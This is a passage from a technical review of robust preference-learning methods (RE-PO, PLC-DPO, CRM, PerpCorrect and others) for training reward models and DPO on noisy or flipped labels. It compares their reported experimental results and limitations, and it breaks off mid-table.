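The embeddings come from an existing reward model that stays fixed. Because the model doesn't change, it can't reinforce its own mistakes, but it keeps any bias it has already learned. Pan and colleagues note that their method assumes clean labels agree with the labels of similar examples more than wrong labels do. If labelers consistently reward flattery, the wrong labels on flattering responses will agree with one another.

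The paper also proves an upper limit on the model's true error, but only on the examples that the method selects. The limit includes a term for the wrong labels left among those examples. The proof does not show that this term is small, so the guarantee is useful only if the selection has removed most of the wrong labels.

### Estimating the probability that a label is right

Removing a pair discards whatever the model could have learned from its prompt and responses. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) keeps every pair and estimates the probability that its label is right. It treats the correctness of each label as a hidden variable and uses expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating hidden variables and updating a model with those estimates.

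Each annotator k has an estimated reliability ηₖ, the probability that one of their labels is correct. (This η is unrelated to the share of pairs that CRM drops.) For a pair with margin m, the probability that the label is right is the w of forward correction, with ηₖ in place of 1−ε:

w = σ(m) ηₖ / [ σ(m) ηₖ + σ(−m) (1−ηₖ) ]

Suppose the margin is −2, so that the model gives the label a probability of 0.12. RE-PO starts every annotator at a reliability of 0.9. The formula then gives

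w = (0.12 × 0.9) / (0.12 × 0.9 + 0.88 × 0.1) = 0.55

The label is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong, because annotators with this reliability rarely make mistakes. The result changes considerably with the annotator:

| Annotator's estimated reliability | Probability that the label is right, w | Pull toward the label, w − σ(m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
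| 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

Plain DPO would have a pull of 0.88 in every row. RE-PO trains on the recorded label with weight w and on its reverse with weight 1−w. Unlike forward correction, which has the same gradient, it estimates the flip rate during training.

Cao and colleagues write that when w approaches zero, the loss "flips the optimization direction toward the true preference". The DPO version does not do this when the annotator's reliability is above one half, because w is then always larger than σ(m) and each update still moves the model toward the recorded label. A flipped label loses most of its influence, but the model has to learn the correct preference from other pairs.

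After each training step, RE-PO updates the annotators' estimated reliabilities, treating agreement with the model as evidence that an annotator is reliable. If an annotator with a reliability of 0.9 has four labels in a batch, with margins of 2, 2, 0 and −2, the labels' values of w are 0.99, 0.99, 0.90 and 0.55, which average 0.85. The default setting moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward this average, to just under 0.90.

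Cao and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities already match people's true preferences. In the earlier example, where a flip rate of 0.2 lowers a 90% preference for A to 74%, the reliability estimate converges to the correct 0.8 if the model predicts 90%. If the model has instead fit the flipped labels and predicts 74%, the labels look exactly as expected from a perfect annotator, so the estimate rises to 1 and RE-PO would treat every label as correct. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to assign high confidence to wrong labels, though they did not see this happen in their tests.

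Estimating a separate reliability for each annotator requires a record of who labeled each pair. Without one, Cao and colleagues treat all labels as coming from a single annotator, so the method estimates one flip rate for the whole dataset. They also tested it on MultiPref, which identifies its 227 annotators. The method assigned most of them high reliability and gave a minority much less weight. Some of that minority may have been careless, while others may have had unusual tastes.

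### Choosing between clean, flip and tie

PLC-DPO, from Cho and colleagues, can push the model in the opposite direction from a label. It also has a separate treatment for pairs without a clear better response. The method first standardizes each margin:

z = (m − μ) / s

where μ and s are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the margins. A pair with z = −2 therefore has a margin two standard deviations below average. PLC-DPO then computes three scores, shown here with its default settings:

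- clean: a + z/0.55
- flip: b − z/0.55
- tie: c − |z|/1.15

The constants a, b and c set how much each option counts before the margin has any effect. The method takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the total, so the resulting weights add up to one. The clean weight applies to the ordinary DPO loss and the flip weight to the loss for the reversed label. The tie weight applies to log(1 + e^|m|), which is lowest at a margin of zero.

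PLC-DPO mixes this corrected loss with plain DPO. The corrected loss makes up at most 85% of the total, and its share depends on how far the largest of the three weights exceeds one third. If the weights are equal, PLC-DPO uses only plain DPO for that pair.

The next table assumes that the margins have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. It also assumes that a, b and c are equal, because Cho and colleagues do not list their values. The RE-PO column uses a reliability of 0.9.

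| Margin m | z | Clean | Flip | Tie | PLC-DPO pull | DPO pull | RE-PO pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −2 | 0% | 99% | 0% | −0.22 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 0.05 | −0.17 | 25% | 46% | 29% | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.28 |

In the first row, the model gives the label a probability of 38%, which is only mild disagreement. RE-PO estimates an 85% chance that the label is right. PLC-DPO gives 99% of the weight to the flipped label because the margin is low compared with those of other pairs, so it trains the model against the original label.

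In the second row, the flip option has the largest weight even though the model slightly agrees with the label. Some margins are always below average, so PLC-DPO will lean toward flipping some labels even if none are wrong. When Cho and colleagues flipped 5% of the labels in a test, the method gave 26% of the total weight to flips. Errors already in the dataset may explain part of the difference. Cho and colleagues caution that the weights guide training and do not measure how many labels are wrong.

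With equal constants, the tie option never has the largest weight, and a pair with an average margin gets plain DPO. Cho and colleagues consider plain DPO a safe default when the evidence is weak, but it still pushes the model toward an arbitrary choice if the two responses are equally good.

PLC-DPO has several safeguards against self-confirmation. It uses plain DPO for the first 7% of training, while the margins are still uninformative, and then phases in the corrections. It also detaches the three weights, so they are held constant when the gradient is computed. Otherwise the model could lower its loss by changing how the method classifies a pair instead of learning a preference.

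Detaching the weights removes this shortcut within a single step, but the next step computes new weights from the updated model, so an early mistake can still affect later classifications. The warm-up also trains on the unfiltered labels, so a bias the model learns early will influence the first corrections. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the margins may be misleading when the model and its frozen reference share systematic errors.

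### Starting from trusted pairs

*Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presents PerpCorrect, which cleans a dataset before the main training begins. It trains a separate language model on about 50 trusted pairs, then uses that model to compute the log-perplexity of each response in the noisy dataset, which is the average negative log-probability per token. If the chosen response has a higher log-perplexity than the rejected one, the label is suspect. PerpCorrect fits two bell curves to the differences in log-perplexity between chosen and rejected responses, one for clean labels and one for flipped labels, and reverses every label whose difference is beyond the point where the curves cross.

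The accuracy of this step depends on how far apart the curves are. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped and each curve has a standard deviation of 1. If the curves are centered at −1 and 1, reversing the labels beyond the crossing point leaves about 11% of labels wrong. If they are centered at −2 and 2, it leaves under 2% wrong. To move the curves further apart, PerpCorrect repeatedly adds the most clear-cut pairs from the noisy data to the separate model's training set, after reversing the labels it classifies as wrong. In a dataset of 50,000 pairs, adding 1% brings in 500 pairs, ten times the number of trusted ones, so the training signal then comes largely from the separate model's own classifications.

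The measure may also favor long responses, because perplexity as Kong and colleagues define it covers the prompt as well as the response. Suppose a 50-token prompt has an average surprise of 3 per token and both responses have an average of 1. The combined average is 2 with a 50-token response but 1.4 with a 200-token response. If the labeler chose the short response, its higher combined average would make the pair look mislabeled, even though the two responses have the same average surprise. Training on the trusted pairs could offset this effect, but 50 pairs may be too few to do so across many kinds of prompts.

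### Other signals from the model itself

*CompassDPO* (2026) is the revised version of wDPO, which appeared in March 2026. It is designed for safety training and aims to limit how much unreliable pairs distort DPO's updates on each batch. It uses the DPO margin as its guide, so it needs no separate reward model. The margin comes from the model being trained and has the same weaknesses as the margin in PLC-DPO.

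Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, train a small network to weight each pair. Its inputs are the DPO margin and the sum of the two responses' DPO rewards. The method makes a trial update to the language model, measures the result with a separate test loss, and adjusts the small network so that pairs whose updates lower this loss get more weight. Earlier methods of this kind used trusted labels for the test. Qu and colleagues instead translate the prompt from English to Chinese and back, and check whether the model still prefers the same response. They use only pairs on which the model is at least 60% confident.

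A model can lower its loss on this test by being more confident as well as more consistent. If the model has a margin of 1 with both versions of a prompt, its preference is consistent and the loss is 0.31. If both margins rise to 2, the loss falls to 0.13. The method therefore favors labels that strengthen the model's current preferences. The two responses also stay the same when the prompt changes, so a model that always prefers the longer one will pass the test easily.

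Qu and colleagues prove that the right weights can recover the true preferences. In the example where flips reduce a 90% preference for A to 74%, each label for A would need about 3.2 times the weight of a label for B. But the proof assumes that the test loss uses clean preferences, so it does not cover the translation test. In most of their experimental settings, results with the translation test were similar to or better than those with trusted labels. They suggest that the trusted sample may have been too unrepresentative to be a strong comparison.

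### What a single label can reveal

Even a perfect model could not identify every flipped label in a typical dataset. In a dataset of 60,000 pairs with a true margin of 2, about 7,200 labels would favor the weaker response even if none were flipped. If some labels were flipped at random, no one could use the data to tell the flipped labels from these sincere but uncommon choices.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that finding every flipped label from one label per pair requires true margins that grow with log n, where n is the number of pairs. For 60,000 pairs, log n is about 11. At that margin, a judge would pick the weaker response only about once in 60,000 pairs, so nearly every label against the better response would be a flip. Preferences this strong are plausible for questions of fact, such as the length of a leap year,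 but much less so for questions of taste, such as what to name a kitten.

Their own method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a reliability weight w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of its label as w σ(m) + (1−w) σ(−m). It also penalizes low weights, so that it takes stronger evidence to declare a label wrong. Without this penalty, choosing the w that makes each label most probable would set w to 1 for every positive margin m and 0 for every negative one, and every disagreement between the model and a label would count as a flipped label.

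Luo and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with enough data, this method recovers the true direction of preference and identifies the flipped labels on pairs with sufficiently large margins. The result holds even when a fixed share of the labels is flipped, but it requires the initial fit to already point in the right direction. The initial fit usually does so when labels are flipped at random at a rate below one half, but it may not when labels consistently favor flattery.

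## Experiments with randomly flipped labels

Nobody knows for certain which labels in a real dataset are wrong, so most tests of these methods create wrong labels on purpose. Researchers take a preference dataset, treat its labels as correct, and swap the chosen and rejected responses in randomly selected pairs, usually between 5% and 40% of them. They train every method on the same altered data, then test the trained models on data without the added flips.

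These experiments commonly report accuracy and win rate. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs, with their original labels, on which the trained model scores the chosen response higher. Random guessing gives 50%. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, usually another model, picks the trained model's answer over a baseline's. A tie counts as half a win, so 50% means that the two win equally often.

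The added flips come on top of errors that the dataset already contains. If a share *a* of the original labels is wrong and researchers flip a share *b* at random, the total share of wrong labels is

a(1−b) + b(1−a)

When Min and colleagues rechecked HH-RLHF, they found that 13% of the labels were wrong in one sample and 33% in another. Flipping 40% of the labels at random would raise the error rate to about 43% and 47%, close to the 50% at which labels carry no information. The held-out labels also contain the original errors, so a model that always agreed with people's true preferences could match at most 87% of them in the first case and 67% in the second.

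### Reward models trained on flipped pairs

Zhang and colleagues tested CRM, in which two reward models select training pairs for each other, against plain training and against reward-model versions of cDPO, rDPO and ROPO. Every reward model in the main comparison started from Llama-3.2-3B and was trained on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback or Skywork-Reward, a curated set of 80,000 pairs. The table shows the average of five accuracy scores. Two are for held-out pairs from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and three are for RewardBench, a separate benchmark of chat, safety and reasoning, with one score for each training dataset.

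| Labels flipped | Plain training | cDPO | rDPO | ROPO | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.6 | 72.6 | 74.1 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| 20% | 67.8 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 69.7 | 74.2 |
| 40% | 62.8 | 61.9 | 62.3 | 57.7 | 68.2 |

With 20% of labels flipped, the three robust losses beat plain training by about 2 points. With 40% flipped, all three fall below it.

One number behind the 62.8 looks like a copying error. For plain training on UltraFeedback with 40% flips, the overall RewardBench score and all four section scores are identical to those for plain training on HH-RLHF with no flips. Leaving that test out for every method gives 61.9 for plain training, 60.2 for cDPO, 60.3 for rDPO, 58.3 for ROPO and 67.3 for CRM. Plain training still scores higher than the robust losses, though by small margins over cDPO and rDPO.

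For rDPO, this fits the theory that it needs about 25 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 40% as with clean labels. ROPO came last because it learned almost nothing from HH-RLHF at that rate, with an accuracy of 53% on held-out pairs and 51% on RewardBench. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, though, it scored highest of the five methods, at 65%.

The effect of flipped labels also depended on the dataset. Reversing 20% of the labels lowered the plain model's RewardBench score by less than 1 point when it was trained on HH-RLHF and by 14 points when it was trained on Skywork-Reward. Skywork-Reward has half as many pairs, so it has fewer correct labels to offset the flipped ones. The Skywork-Reward model's score also had more room to drop, since it was 84% before any labels were flipped, compared with 67% for the HH-RLHF model.

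CRM has the highest average at every flip rate. Its lead over plain training is 4.3 points with no flipped labels, 6.4 points at 20% and 5.4 points at 40%. The 4.3-point lead without added flips suggests that CRM does not work mainly by removing them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that CRM helps there because the original datasets already contain unreliable pairs. Extra computation is a less likely explanation, because two 3-billion-parameter Qwen models trained with CRM reached 77.2% on RewardBench, while a single 7-billion-parameter model that took nearly as much computation reached 73.0%.

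Most of CRM's lead over plain training comes from the reasoning section of RewardBench. With 40% of labels flipped, CRM led by only 1.1 points on held-out HH-RLHF pairs and 1.5 on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. When trained on HH-RLHF, it led by 9.9 points on RewardBench, scoring 86% on reasoning against 72% for plain training. It did worse than plain training on safety (69% against 71%) and on the harder chat comparisons (35% against 44%). Even without added flips, CRM led by 19 points on reasoning and was within 2 points of plain training on the other sections. HH-RLHF consists of conversations labeled for helpfulness and harmlessness, so it is unclear why removing its wrong labels would mainly improve reasoning.

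Zhang and colleagues also checked whether a high loss identifies the flipped pairs. After training on data with 40% flips, they took the 40% of pairs with the highest loss. Of these, 83% had flipped labels with CRM and 78% with plain training, compared with the 40% expected from a random selection. Discarding the high-loss pairs would leave flips in about 11% of the remaining data with CRM and about 15% with plain training. When errors are random, a reward model's own loss is therefore a good indicator of which labels are wrong, even without a second model.

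In a further test, they trained one reward model on the original labels and another on data with 30% of the labels flipped, then used each to train a language model by reinforcement learning. A separate reward model stood in for a human expert. The language model trained with the original labels had a win rate of 74.3%, and the other had a win rate of 48.7%. With the reward model trained on flipped labels, the stand-in expert's scores also began to fall late in training, as the language model drifted further from its starting point.

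### Fifteen noisy-label methods on a small network

Pan and colleagues compared SelectiveRM, their optimal-transport method, with 15 methods from noisy-label learning. They trained a three-layer network to predict labels from an existing reward model's fixed embeddings, without fine-tuning a language model. Each label describes a single response and is 1 if a rating such as helpfulness was above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The researchers flipped 20% of the training labels in each class. The table gives the mean squared error on unaltered test labels for a selection of the methods (lower is better).

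| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Forward correction | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| Co-teaching | 0.080 | 0.116 | 0.082 |
| Negative label smoothing | 0.073 | 0.111 | 0.074 |
| LabelWave (chooses when to stop training) | 0.069 | 0.110 | 0.067 |
| ILDE (estimates a soft label per example) | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

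All 15 methods improved on plain training on all three datasets. Co-teaching, the method that CRM builds on, was among the weakest. A small network on fixed embeddings is probably less able to memorize wrong labels than a language model with all its layers trained, so methods that prevent memorization may help less. The embeddings also come from a model that had already learned to judge responses.

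The error measure makes it hard to tell how much the ranking of responses improved. Suppose a network has unlimited data and every response clearly deserves either a 1 or a 0. With 20% of labels flipped, it learns to predict 0.8 for good responses and 0.2 for bad ones. Its squared error is 0.04, although it ranks every good response above every bad one. Stretching the predictions back to 1 and 0 would remove the error without changing the order, and only the order decides which response a reward model prefers. Forward correction, which aims to undo this shrinkage, lowered the error only slightly, so the better methods probably improved more than just the scale of the predictions.

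When labels describe single responses, flipping both classes at the same rate can also corrupt one class more than the other. The published results for HelpSteer imply that only about one test label in ten belongs to the rarer class. If the training data have the same balance and 20% of labels are flipped, then out of every 100 labels, 8 of the 10 rare ones stay the same and 18 of the other 90 become rare ones, so 18 of the 26 labels now in the rarer class (about 69%) are wrong. Preference pairs avoid this problem as long as the order of the two responses is arbitrary.

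The gains shrank when Pan and colleagues used these reward models to train a language model. On PKU-SafeRLHF, SelectiveRM's error was 36% below that of plain training. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained with each reward model, the share of safe answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, was 74.5% with SelectiveRM and 72.7% with the plainly trained model. With 2,000 test cases, each figure has a standard error of about 1 point, so chance could account for the difference. On a set of toxicity questions, the shares were 26.8% and 21.7%.

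### DPO on flipped pairs

Zhang and colleagues also tested plain DPO, with GPT-4 comparing its answers with reference answers on 300 prompts per task.

| Labels flipped | Helpful dialogue | Harmless dialogue | Summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.0 | 71.0 | 68.5 |
| 20% | 83.5 | 69.5 | 56.0 |
| 40% | 78.5 | 76.0 | 46.5 |

Flipping 20% of the labels hardly affected results on the two dialogue tasks but clearly hurt summarization. The harmlessness score rose at 40%, more likely by chance than because wrong labels help. CRM's version of DPO averaged 76.3% over the three tasks and three flip rates, compared with 71.6% for rDPO, the best of the other methods.

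Cho and colleagues, who proposed PLC-DPO, ran the widest comparison of DPO variants, but it is unclear which method they call rDPO. The name usually refers to the robust loss from Chowdhury and colleagues, but the PLC-DPO paper's list of baselines credits it to a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues on separating length from quality in DPO. That method penalizes long answers and is unrelated to flipped labels. The PLC-DPO paper cites Chowdhury and colleagues elsewhere for robust losses, and its appendix gives no rDPO settings that would show which loss the researchers used. The tables below therefore put the name in quotation marks, and the results under it are not evidence for or against loss correction.

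In their main test with flipped labels, Cho and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback and used a reward model to judge its answers to the Vicuna benchmark's 80 prompts. The baseline was a model trained with DPO on the unaltered labels.

| Method | 0% flipped | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |
| ROPO | 58.8 | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
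| RE-PO | 61.3 | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| Dr.DPO | 53.1 | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
| γ-PO | 52.5 | 51.9 | 48.8 | 43.8 | 31.3 |
| "rDPO" | 54.4 | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |

PLC-DPO and ROPO had win rates above 50% even with 30% of labels flipped, while the other four methods fell well below 50%. Smaller differences are weak evidence, because a win rate measured on 80 prompts has a standard error of up to 5.6 points. Sampling error may explain why PLC-DPO and ROPO both did better with 20% of labels flipped than with none.

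The table leaves out DPO trained on the same labels, flips included, so it does not show whether the four weaker methods improve on that baseline. Cho and colleagues made that comparison with Qwen2.5-7B on two other datasets, Nectar and ORPO-mix. Each of their figures is an average over three benchmarks.

| Method | Nectar, 0% flipped | 20% | 30% | ORPO-mix, 0% flipped | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
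| PLC-DPO | 50.0 | 56.5 | 72.3 | 50.9 | 60.5 | 69.5 |
| ROPO | 25.9 | 56.5 | 69.3 | 50.3 | 62.0 | 68.7 |
| RE-PO | 46.0 | 49.4 | 55.1 | 49.2 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Dr.DPO | 46.2 | 51.8 | 54.3 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 51.9 |
| γ-PO | 47.7 | 48.0 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 48.6 | 51.1 |
| "rDPO" | 48.3 | 44.4 | 48.1 | 50.0 | 40.2 | 41.5 |

The scores rise with the flip rate because the DPO baseline gets worse, not because the methods benefit from wrong labels. With 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO and ROPO win about 70% of comparisons, while RE-PO, Dr.DPO and γ-PO mostly stay close to DPO.

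The choice of β may explain part of this split. The methods shared a β of 0.01, a tenth of the value Zhang and colleagues used for DPO. At that setting, if training has raised the log-probability of a chosen response by 50 relative to the rejected one, the margin is only 0.5 and the model gives the label a probability of 62%. A flipped pair with a margin of −0.5 gets 38%. Dr.DPO, at its default setting, would weight the clean pair only 1.6 times as heavily as the flipped one. RE-PO also works from the raw margin, so small margins make its weights similar across pairs. PLC-DPO standardizes the margins first, and the full version of ROPO discards the pairs with the highest loss, so neither depends as much on margin size. A larger β might have made the other methods more effective.

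### The cost of robust methods on unaltered data

A developer who does not know the flip rate also needs to know how much performance a robust method loses when most labels are right. Cho and colleagues compared the six methods with DPO on four datasets without adding any flips. The results cover 57 combinations of dataset, language model and benchmark.

| Method | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar | ORPO-mix | All 57 |
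|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 60.5 |
| "rDPO" | 45.4 | 78.9 | 49.2 | 48.1 | 55.5 |
| Dr.DPO | 50.2 | 52.7 | 48.5 | 49.2 | 50.3 |
| γ-PO | 49.6 | 51.2 | 48.7 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
| RE-PO | 48.0 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| ROPO | 59.6 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 48.9 | 46.7 |

ROPO does nearly as well as PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback but much worse than DPO on HH-Golden and Nectar. HH-Golden uses prompts from HH-RLHF and replaces the preferred responses with better ones, so its labels should be unusually reliable. When labels are reliable, the pairs that contradict the model would correct its mistakes, but ROPO down-weights or discards many of them. On Nectar, ROPO does much worse than DPO with the original labels but much better with 30% of them flipped, so it is a risky choice for a developer who cannot estimate the noise.

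The overall averages depend heavily on HH-Golden. Without it, the average for "rDPO" falls from 55.5% to 47.1% and the average for PLC-DPO from 60.5% to 55.6%. The 57 combinations come from ten trained models per method, each tested on several benchmarks, so they amount to far fewer than 57 independent tests.

Label smoothing slightly reduced performance in the same paper's tests on UltraFeedback, where cDPO averaged about 46% against DPO over three language models and seven benchmarks. In the reward-model tests from Zhang and colleagues, cDPO did not reduce performance on unaltered data, while rDPO improved it by 1.6 points and ROPO by 0.6.

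HH-RLHF itself is a useful check because its label errors are real. Cho and colleagues report average win rates against DPO on this dataset of 56.5% for PLC-DPO, 53.1% for ROPO, 52.0% for "rDPO" and 46.7% for RE-PO. The best result is 6.5 points above 50%, compared with about 20 points above on the two datasets with 30% random flips.

### Flips that depend on the pair

*When Human Preferences Flip* tests FA-DPO on labels that are not flipped at random. FA-DPO estimates a separate flip rate for each pair. A logistic model computes each label's flip probability from features such as response length, and the researchers reverse every label whose probability exceeds 0.8. They adjust the logistic model to flip the desired share of the labels. The table gives results for Pythia-1B, a small language model. The win rates compare each trained model with the version before preference training.

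| Dataset and method | Accuracy, 0% flipped | Accuracy, 40% | Win rate, 0% | Win rate, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 68.2 | 51.9 | 67.0 | 64.4 |
| UltraFeedback, rDPO | 70.1 | 47.7 | 65.6 | 57.8 |
| UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | 73.1 | 70.8 | 66.9 | 69.8 |
| HH-Golden, DPO | 98.9 | 58.6 | 87.0 | 26.9 |
| HH-Golden, rDPO | 96.8 | 56.8 | 77.3 | 54.1 |
| HH-Golden, FA-DPO | 99.6 | 98.8 | 88.7 | 78.6 |

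FA-DPO keeps an accuracy of 98.8% on HH-Golden with 40% of the labels reversed. A rule decides which labels to reverse, so a method that learns the rule can undo most of the damage. No method could reliably reach this accuracy with random flips, because they destroy information. The features FA-DPO uses to find the flipped labels also include those used to generate the flips. A harder test restricted FA-DPO to the length features, but it still had a better description of the errors than a developer would have for real labels.

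The rDPO in this table is the robust loss from Chowdhury and colleagues. On unaltered HH-Golden, its win rate was 77.3%, compared with 87.0% for DPO. In the PLC-DPO paper, a method also called rDPO won 78.9% of its comparisons with DPO on a dataset of the same name. These conflicting results do not prove that the two papers ran different losses, because they used different language models and judges, but they are another reason not to combine the papers' results.

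Systematic errors may also do more harm than random ones. On HH-Golden, reversing 20% of the labels by this rule lowered DPO's win rate from 87.0% to 30.0%. When Zhang and colleagues flipped labels at random at the same rate, DPO lost 2.5 points on helpful dialogue. The two experiments differed in many other ways that could have contributed to this gap, including the size of the language model and the data.

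Two other papers test their methods against several DPO variants. Qu and colleagues randomly flipped labels in summarization and dialogue data and report that meta-reweighted DPO improves results most at medium and high flip rates. Wang and colleagues report that UDPO outperforms earlier methods across several datasets. They treat the flip rate in their loss as a setting to tune, so their results also depend on how well a developer can choose it.

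### Why the rankings disagree

ROPO appears in three of these studies, so its results help show how well the studies agree. The table shows how many points it gained or lost relative to plain training or plain DPO.

| Test | No added flips | Highest flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, reward-model accuracy | +0.6 | −5.1 (40%) |
| Cho and colleagues, win rate, Nectar | −24.1 | +19.3 (30%) |
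| Cho and colleagues, win rate, ORPO-mix | +0.3 | +18.7 (30%) |
| *When Human Preferences Flip*, accuracy, UltraFeedback | +2.5 | +2.2 (40%) |
| *When Human Preferences Flip*, win rate, HH-Golden | −16.5 | +22.4 (40%) |

Some of the disagreement comes from the use of two measures, accuracy and win rate. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, a model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels flipped ranked only 51.9% of the test pairs correctly, hardly better than guessing. Yet it won 64.4% of its comparisons with the starting model, almost as many as when trained without flips. A language model can apparently learn to write answers that a judge likes without learning to rank other models' answers. The method with the highest accuracy may therefore not have the highest win rate.

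Chance strongly affects results in the smaller tests. Cho and colleagues trained plain DPO with three random seeds and compared all three models with one of them. The average win rate on Vicuna was 41.3%. Since a model compared with itself should score 50%, the other two must have averaged about 37%. Changing only the seed therefore shifted DPO's win rate by about 13 points, more than most of the gaps between neighboring methods in the Vicuna table. PLC-DPO averaged 66.3% in the same test, with a standard deviation of 7 points, so its advantage over DPO there is probably real. Most other results come from a single training run. The accuracy figures in *When Human Preferences Flip* are averages over five runs, but each run tests the same trained model on a new sample of pairs.

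Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. Cho and colleagues varied six settings of PLC-DPO one at a time, and the average win rate over three benchmarks ranged from 52.9% to 64.4%. Their main tests used one fixed set of values, chosen from three they had compared, and the published settings for the other methods. Zhang and colleagues chose the share of pairs for CRM to drop at each flip rate, so the method relied on rough knowledge of the noise level. With 40% flips, CRM scored 74.4% on RewardBench when it dropped the chosen 30% of pairs, but 69.8% when it dropped 10% or 40%. Plain training scored 64.4%. The paper gives the formulas for cDPO and rDPO but not the flip rates the researchers entered, and rDPO is especially sensitive to that value.

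Researchers also have an interest in their own methods doing well. CRM, SelectiveRM, PLC-DPO and FA-DPO each came first overall in the paper that introduced it. Dr.DPO, γ-PO, RE-PO and ROPO come from other groups, and in the tests by Cho and colleagues none of them beat DPO by more than 0.3 points on average over the 57 combinations. The original results may still be right, since the methods may need different settings for a new model or dataset. But a developer who adopts one of them without retuning it should expect results closer to those of Cho and colleagues than to those in the paper that introduced it.

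### What random flips leave out

Random flips favor methods that rely on the model's own confidence, because correct labels outnumber flipped ones among every kind of pair. When 20% of labels were flipped at random, PLC-DPO, one such method, gave flipped pairs an average flip weight of 47% and the other pairs 20%. Cho and colleagues also tested it with flips on what they call hard pairs. At the same rate, the average flip weights were 40% for flipped pairs and 42% for the others, so they no longer separated the two groups. When 5% of labels were flipped on hard pairs, the weights were 7% and 28%, so PLC-DPO treated the flipped labels as more reliable than the rest. Some of the other labels may have been wrong from the start, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

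Experimenters also know the flip rate, which is constant across the dataset, and can tune each method to it. Real errors probably cluster on difficult pairs, so no single setting would suit a whole dataset. Some experiments remove the difficult pairs. Before adding flips to UltraFeedback, *When Human Preferences Flip* removed pairs whose scores differed by 0.5 or less, which reduced the training set from 61,100 pairs to 42,400. The remaining pairs have clearer winners, so reversing their labels creates clear errors. In the full dataset, many flips would fall on near-ties, where the opposite label is almost as reasonable.

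These tests also can't show whether a method strengthens a bias that the labelers share, because the test labels usually come from the same source as the training labels. If labelers favor flattery, researchers who add random flips treat those choices as correct in both training and testing. A method that resisted the bias would then have lower measured accuracy, because its better answers would be counted as errors.

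## Experiments with ambiguous pairs and ties

A tied pair has no true preference, so a method can at best avoid learning a false one. Developers could keep the label, soften it toward 50%, drop the pair, or train the model to score the two responses similarly. Experiments suggest that near-ties do little harm if developers drop them or mark them as ties. Pairs on which people disagree are harder to handle, because each option changes whose preferences the model learns.

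### What each option does to the margin

DPO has no way to record a tie. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, added one with a statistical model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. It assumes that a judge declares a tie when the difference between two items is too small to notice. Chen and colleagues chose a setting at which two equally good responses tie half the time. For a pair with margin m, the probabilities are then

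P(chosen wins) = σ(m − 1.1)

P(tie) = 8 σ(m − 1.1) σ(−m − 1.1)

For pairs with a clear winner, the loss is the ordinary one with a fixed target margin of 1.1. For ties, training raises the model's probability of a tie, which is highest when the margin is zero.

The next table shows how each option affects the margin of a tied pair. A negative number means training favors the response labeled as rejected. The last row is the loss PLC-DPO uses for its tie option.

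| Treatment | m = −2 | m = −0.5 | m = 0.5 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the label (DPO) | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Soft label of 50% | 0.38 | 0.12 | −0.12 | −0.38 |
| Drop the pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rao–Kupper tie loss | 0.67 | 0.19 | −0.19 | −0.67 |
| PLC-DPO tie loss | 0.88 | 0.62 | −0.62 | −0.88 |

Keeping the label on a tied pair does less harm if the dataset has many similar ties with random labels. Half of the labels then favor each side, so their average gradient equals that of a 50% soft label. However, a flexible model can memorize the individual labels.

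### Adding ties to DPO

Chen and colleagues tested these options on translation. A language model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher one labeled as chosen. Adding the tied pairs to DPO's training data made the translations worse at nearly every level of drift from the reference model. With the tie loss, models trained with the added pairs translated about as well as those trained with DPO on clear pairs alone, and they drifted less.

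Dropping ties therefore seems to be a reasonable default, though keeping them usefully limits drift. Ties made up half of the training pairs in this experiment, so the effects would probably be smaller in a dataset with fewer ties.

The margins on new pairs show a problem with methods that treat a small margin as a sign of ambiguity. The table gives their average and standard deviation at β = 0.1.

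| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
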